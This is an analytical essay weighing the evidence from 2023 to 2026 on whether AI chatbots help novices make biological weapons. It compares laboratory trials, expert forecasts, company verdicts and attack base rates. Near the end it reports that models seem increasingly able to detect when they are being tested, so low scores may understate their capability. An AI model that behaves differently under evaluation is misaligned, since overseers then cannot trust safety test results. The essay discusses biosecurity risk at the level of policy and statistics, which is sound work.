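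Nemesys Insights, a consultancy, designed the scoring for Reflection's trial, and four of its staff are among Gupta's co-authors, so the two trials had access to similar expertise. Both reported no material uplift in biology, but only Gupta's result carries much weight, because that trial had 139 people in its biology part, control groups and a decision rule set in advance. Reflection's trial had 20 people, no control groups and no such rule.

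### The trial nobody has published

Reflection wrote that it was in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models. As of October 2026, no one appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model, or one with trained biologists, the people who gained in Anthropic's written exercise. The best laboratory evidence still came from models that developers had replaced several times.

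Timing accounts for part of this. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models. The size of a useful trial is a bigger obstacle. If about 6.6% of novices finish without a model, detecting a doubling of that rate with 80% power would take roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. At 39 four-hour sessions per person, the two groups would need about 78,000 hours of laboratory time. Researchers could use fewer people if they chose easier tasks or measured partial progress, but they would then have to show that progress on those tasks helps predict success on the whole project.

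## Which way the experts erred: testing the rival explanations

The table puts the main verdicts from 2023 to 2026 next to the most relevant evidence that came later.

| Date | Speaker and verdict | Model | User | Task | Compared with | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | MIT classroom exercise: chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible | GPT-4 and others | Non-scientists | Finding out how to get a virus | Nothing | Two controlled studies found no significant gain |
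| July 2023 | Amodei: substantial risk in two to three years | Models of 2025–26 | Many more people | All the missing steps | Google and textbooks | Large gains on screen, little in the laboratory |
| January 2024 | RAND: no measurable change in risk | Two chatbots from 2023 | Teams of researchers | Written plan | Internet | Anthropic found gains on written plans with 2025 models |
| January 2024 | OpenAI: at most a mild uplift | GPT-4 | Experts and students | Written answers | Internet | Experts with a 2026 model clearly beat a control group |
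| December 2024 | Peppin and colleagues: no meaningful increase in risk | Models then on sale | Anyone | A whole attack | Internet | A model beat virologists on a test by April 2025 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: can't rule out significant help | Claude Opus 4 | People with basic technical training | Making and using a weapon | Tools of 2023 | Laboratory trial that included Opus 4 found no significant gain |
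| July 2025 | OpenAI: treat as High, without definitive evidence | ChatGPT agent | Novices with some training | Making a known threat | Tools of 2021 | Same trial, with other models from those months |
| February 2026 | Hong and colleagues: no large gain, perhaps a modest one | Mid-2025 models | Novices | Laboratory tasks | Internet | No published trial with newer models |
| February 2026 | Zhang and colleagues: 4.16 times as accurate | Mid-2025 models | Novices | Biology on a computer | Internet | A larger trial found no material uplift on written biology plans |
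| June 2026 | Anthropic: can significantly help well-resourced attackers | Mythos 5 without safeguards | Well-resourced attackers | Chemical or biological weapons | Not stated | None yet |
| 2026 | Reflection AI: no material uplift | Beam | Novices | Written plan | Kimi K3, another model | None yet |

Hardly any two of these verdicts address the same question. Even Hong's and Zhang's teams, whose verdicts come closest, set different tasks. So counting the alarming and reassuring verdicts won't show which way the experts erred.

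People explain the record in four ways. Some think the experts exaggerated the danger, in which case their forecasts should have been too high and their later verdicts should have become steadily less alarmed. Others think the experts were too reassured, in which case their forecasts should have been too low and their later verdicts should have become more alarmed. A third explanation is that the models changed and the experts updated properly, so their views moved about as far as each new result justified. Finally, different experts may have erred in opposite directions. Only the first two explanations imply a directional bias across the field, meaning that experts repeatedly erred in the same direction.

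### Forecasts against outcomes

Climate scientists have faced similar accusations. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) collected studies that compared old projections with later measurements. In 2001, for example, the UN's climate panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The paper concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because their profession values restraint and critics punish overstatement.

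The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called the evidence for this habit "weak tea" and named dramatic forecasts that had failed, including one of imminent global cooling. The answer depends partly on which forecasts someone collects. Few forecasts about chatbots and biology had both a number and a known outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, collected two sets that did.

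One group of experts was too reassured. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of them expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, a few months after the survey. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

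The other set was too alarmed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would finish the core tasks in Hong's laboratory trial.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17), median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (30), median forecast | 8% | 16% |
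| All 77, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Chance could explain the overestimate for the internet group, but not the one for the model group. If novices in the internet group had a 12% chance of finishing, five or fewer of the 76 would finish about 9% of the time. If the superforecasters' 16% had been right for the model group, four or fewer of its 77 people would finish less than once in 200 trials.

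The virologists were furthest off, but not mainly because they feared chatbots. Their forecasts imply that a model would raise a novice's chances by about a third, the smallest relative gain of the three rows. Their larger mistake was to think that nearly a third of untrained people could do the work with the internet alone. Specialists may forget how hard their own routine was to learn. (The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between them are noisy.)

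Hong and colleagues give another reason not to attribute the overshoot to alarm. They cite research showing that forecasters usually overestimate the effects of whatever a social science trial is testing. A forecaster can overestimate the benefits of a job-training scheme without being alarmed by it, and the same habit could inflate forecasts about chatbots.

Similar kinds of people greatly overestimated how long models would take to match specialists on a hard test and also overestimated how much models would help beginners in the laboratory.

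The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. By the time Parry and colleagues ran the later one, o3 had met that condition, yet their median forecast for a similar disaster was still 0.3%. The panels and definitions differed somewhat, so this doesn't prove that anyone contradicted themselves. But either the 1.5% was too high or the later 0.3% was too low, and estimates this small are probably too imprecise to show which.

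### Amodei's forecast, clause by clause

Amodei's written testimony of July 2023 contains several claims that need separate grades.

He said that some steps need knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". This is partly right. According to Transformer, the Virology Capabilities Test stumps expert virologists even with internet access, so some useful knowledge is hard to look up. But OpenAI's researchers found in 2024 that dangerous information was easier to get online than they had expected.

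He was right that the models of 2023 filled in such steps "incompletely and unreliably". Every careful study of those models found the same.

Amodei's forecast of "a substantial risk" within two to three years is hard to grade because he gave no probability. Suppose he meant 25% and a sceptic would have said 5%. If the event didn't happen, the sceptic had given that outcome a 95% chance and Amodei had given it 75%, which favours the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.3. Anyone who thinks the forecast failed should therefore lower their opinion of his judgment only slightly.

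He described AI becoming able to "fill in all the missing pieces", and the public evidence doesn't support "all". In Hong's trial, held in the first weeks of the forecast window, the models often gave novices wrong answers about assembling DNA. Near the end of the window, none of the biologists in Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial produced a complete plan. "Many of the missing pieces" would have been a good forecast. No laboratory trial covers the later part of the window, so the forecast's grade for novices could still change.

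Amodei's forecast applied only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". A condition like this can fairly excuse a forecast that doesn't come true. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was too warm for the chemistry involved, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of raising a false alarm. Brysse and colleagues point out that the science behind the warning was not wrong, and that a severe Arctic hole did open in 2011. But a forecaster who can always blame an unmet condition can never be proved wrong. Amodei's forecast can still be tested, because researchers can run models with the safeguards removed, as Hong's team did with the classifiers.

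Finally, he wrote that filling in the pieces "could greatly widen the range of actors" with the technical ability to attack. At the hearing he put it more strongly. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him describing systems that fill in the pieces, "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". Hong's result counts more heavily against the spoken version, because only the written one allows for people getting the knowledge and still failing in the lab.

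Overall, Amodei was right that models would quickly learn a great deal of biology, and his forecast was more accurate than those of most of the experts surveyed. But he seems to have assumed too readily that this knowledge would turn amateurs into capable attackers.

### Which way the revisions ran

A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. If someone expects to be more worried about the same question next year, they already have a reason to be more worried now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests bias, provided the question stays the same.

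Verdicts across the field shifted from alarm in 2023 to reassurance in January 2024 and then to precaution in 2025, and the February 2026 studies had conflicting results. This doesn't look like a one-sided bias, but it isn't strong evidence against one, because the tasks and users kept changing.

The companies steadily revised their verdicts upwards. Anthropic went from calling the effect small in 2023 to claiming in 2026 that a model could provide significant help. OpenAI moved from "at most a mild uplift" to the High label in eighteen months. Companies had, as Transformer wrote, "rapidly changed their tune", but each verdict was about a new and stronger model, so the earlier verdicts could have been correct when they were made.

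Detecting a bias would require repeated estimates of something that doesn't change, and Parry and colleagues have one example. They asked people for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, then asked again after telling them the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 who had predicted the trial best. A single revision doesn't establish a trend, but this one went down while the companies' verdicts were going up.

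OpenAI's phrase "on the cusp" is harder to interpret. The company kept using it for newer models throughout 2025, so either the development it described was less imminent than OpenAI had thought, or the phrase had come to mean that the company didn't know.

### How far a weak null should move belief

Whether experts updated properly depends on how far each result should have moved them. A reader in January 2024 might have given even odds that chatbots give attackers worrying help or give them none, then learned of a trial with 30% power that found no significant difference. If chatbots do help, such a trial misses the effect 70% of the time. If they don't, a trial with a 5% false-positive rate finds no significant difference 95% of the time. The reader should now put the probability that chatbots help at 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95), or 42%.

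So the null result should have lowered the reader's estimate from 50% to 42%. A second, independent null result from the same kind of trial would lower it to 35%, whereas a null result from a single trial with 80% power would have lowered it to 17%. RAND's and OpenAI's studies were about as weak as the first trial at detecting moderate effects, and they were not fully independent. The federal statement that no current model offered uplift, and Peppin and colleagues' conclusion that models don't meaningfully increase the risk, both implied a figure far below 35%.

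The alarming evidence of 2023 should have changed people's minds even less. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a class of students has a 95% chance of collecting frightening answers if chatbots are more useful than a search engine, and a 90% chance if they aren't, because the answers look frightening either way. If a class does collect them, a reader who was 50% confident that chatbots are more useful should become about 51% confident.

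Calling a result "insignificant" also discards information, as Hong's trial shows. By a rough calculation from the trial's ratio of success rates and its confidence interval, someone who began by thinking a doubling of the success rate and no effect equally likely would now give the doubling about a 25% chance. If the starting choice were between a tripling and no effect, the tripling would fall to about 9%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly summarizes the result as "some confidence there was not a large effect".

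But the same calculation applied to the pooled estimate, a 1.42-fold gain across all the tasks, leaves the probability of a doubling at about 51%, almost where it started. Hong and colleagues also put the probability that models helped people through the intermediate steps at 81% to 96%. So people who quote only the number who finished will update in a different direction from those who quote only the intermediate steps, even if both are honest.

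OpenAI's 2024 data have the same problem. The company preferred its corrected tests, which would barely have changed a reader's view and were less informative than the single test of experts' total accuracy. If that single test just passed the 5% level, a reader who started at even odds would become nearly 80% confident that GPT-4 helped by about half a standard deviation. That figure is too high, because the test was chosen after the results were known.

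### Who gains from each verdict

Brysse and colleagues thought that the pressures on climate scientists mostly pushed them toward understatement. After the 1992 ozone warning, a NASA spokesman said the agency wouldn't put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The researchers knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

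AI developers are under pressure both to warn and to reassure, and can profit from either. A warning can bring publicity and favourable rules. Reassurance lets a company release sooner, turn away fewer customers and avoid awkward questions about liability. The most profitable message is probably that a model is strong enough to be dangerous but has safeguards that make it safe to buy. Precautionary classification allows a company to say this.

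Self-interest therefore explains less than it seems to. If a company could have gained from either verdict, its interests don't explain why it chose one over the other. OpenAI wanted to sell its models as much in January 2024 as in July 2025, but its verdicts differed.

Suspicions of commercial bias can also be misplaced. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after the launch of Opus 4, estimates that openly releasing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year on average. A reader commented that the leading AI companies all conveniently agree that open models mean mass death. But the essay advises people who worry about extreme AI risks not to campaign against such releases, because its author thinks open models help with research on the larger danger of people losing control of AI. That advice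 goes against the commercial interests of companies with closed models.

A better way to account for interests is to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's own. Esvelt's null result went against his own warnings. An industry body that includes Anthropic and OpenAI helped pay for Hong's trial, which found little of the effect that would have justified the two companies' safeguards. Reflection AI's verdict deserves less weight because it suited the company.

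### What the absence of attacks shows

Sceptics sometimes point out that chatbots have been available for years and nobody has used one to cause a biological catastrophe. Transformer reported in February 2026 that no real AI-enabled biological attack had happened. How much this proves depends on how often biological attacks happened before chatbots.

RAND cited a count of 36 biological attacks in fifty years, or 0.72 a year. At that rate, three years would bring 2.16 attacks on average, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is 63%. If chatbots had doubled the rate, that chance would still be 19%. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at West Point, counted 38 attacks in the same database, which lowers these chances only slightly, to 60% and 17%.

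Three years like that would therefore be moderate evidence against a doubling, lowering its probability from 50% to about 24%. They would be much weaker evidence against a smaller increase. If chatbots had raised the rate by a quarter, there would still be two or fewer attacks about half the time.

These attacks were also mostly small failures, while the worry is about rare disasters. If the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of three years without one is 99.1%. If chatbots had raised the yearly risk fivefold to 1.5%, that chance would be 95.6%. Someone who began by thinking the two risk levels equally likely should now give the higher one a 49% chance. The lack of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence about whether chatbots have raised the risk, and will remain so for decades.

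American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, according to Transformer, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history killed five people. Many people have the skill, so perhaps few have the motive. I'm wary of applying this to chatbots, though, because the worry is about people who have the motive but lack the skill, and the historical record comes from a time when they had no expert tutor. Even one group with the motive in a generation may be enough to matter. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and wanted to kill many more, but planned its attack badly.

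Outsiders might not hear about near misses either. Transformer quotes Anthropic admitting that it has a limited understanding of the likely attackers, partly because governments restrict information about them.

### Why caution doesn't need a higher probability

The essay on open models suggests how much harm safeguards might prevent. It puts the death toll of COVID at around 30 million and the added yearly chance of a comparable pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1%. At exactly 0.1%, that is 30,000 expected deaths a year. The essay reaches 100,000 by allowing for a higher chance, worse pandemics and copycat attacks. At its lower value of $1 million per life, 30,000 deaths amount to a loss of $30 billion a year. Even if 0.1% is ten times too high, the expected loss is still $3 billion a year, probably far more than it costs to run a narrow filter on biology questions.

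A sceptic and an alarmed expert can support the same safeguards. Missing a real threat would do more harm than guarding against a false one, so it makes sense to act even at a low probability. That difference in harm doesn't make the threat more likely. Someone who believes the probability is 0.1% but reports 1% to be safe counts the size of the disaster twice, once in the forecast and again in the decision to act.

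People use the same probability for other decisions, such as whether to spend the next dollar on chatbot filters or on screening orders for custom DNA. An inflated figure would distort that choice and could later make the forecaster look wrong for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Gavin Schmidt makes a related point that climate scientists who might shade their message to get a better public response don't know with any certainty what the response will be.

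The argument is limited because multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous death toll can justify nearly anything. The harms of restricting chatbots also need to be counted as honestly as the benefits. If a broad ban on answering biology questions slowed medical research enough to cause 30,000 more deaths a year, it would cancel the whole benefit in the essay's example.

Safeguards also make the question harder to settle. If a classifier turns away a would-be attacker, no attack occurs, and the warning that prompted the safeguard can look like a false alarm. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that safeguards could remove nearly all of the added risk. They put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and at 0.4% if companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required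 DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These are opinions about a hypothetical, but if they are right, epidemic statistics would be nearly the same whether AI was dangerous but well safeguarded or not dangerous at all.

Blocked requests are weak evidence, because curious students ask alarming questions too. The evidence has to come from trials with the safeguards off, or possibly from open models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Test results may also become harder to trust. Transformer reports that models seem increasingly able to detect when they are being tested, so a low score might understate what a model can do.

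### What each reading explains

The theory that experts exaggerated explains the MIT paper's bold abstract, the loss of Amodei's conditions as others repeated him, and the forecasts of Hong's trial. It can't explain why most experts predicted that a milestone models reached in 2025 would come after 2030. It is also hard to reconcile with companies publishing their models' failures.

The view that experts were too reassured explains the milestone and how officials and reviewers interpreted the January 2024 studies. It also explains OpenAI's confidence in 2024 that a lack of hands-on skill would limit the danger, a position the company gave up within months. But its supporters must explain away the laboratory trial, in which novices with unguarded models finished no more often than novices without them. They can fairly argue that the trial missed a moderate benefit or tested the wrong people.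 *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

The idea that experts updated their views as the models changed fits the companies' steady upward revisions and the modest downward revision in Parry's survey. It doesn't fit the officials and reviewers who took weak null results as proof, or the campaigners who took an uncontrolled demonstration as proof. It also only partly explains 2025, when OpenAI changed its verdict mainly because the burden of proof had shifted.

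The explanation that different experts erred in opposite directions fits almost any result, because any large group will include some people who are too worried and others who are not worried enough. It is useful only if it predicts who errs in which direction. The two forecasting surveys suggest that the direction of error depended more on the question than on the person. Respondents underestimated how quickly models would gain knowledge and overestimated how much that knowledge would help beginners with hands-on work.

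A test could show that version to be wrong. Most people in Parry's survey lowered their forecasts after seeing Hong's result. The median forecast for a repeat of the trial in 2026 was that 7% of novices with models would finish, and half of the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. But four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%, so the forecasters agreed far more closely than one trial could justify. If they simply anchored on the last result, and newer models give better advice about DNA, their forecasts could easily be too low.
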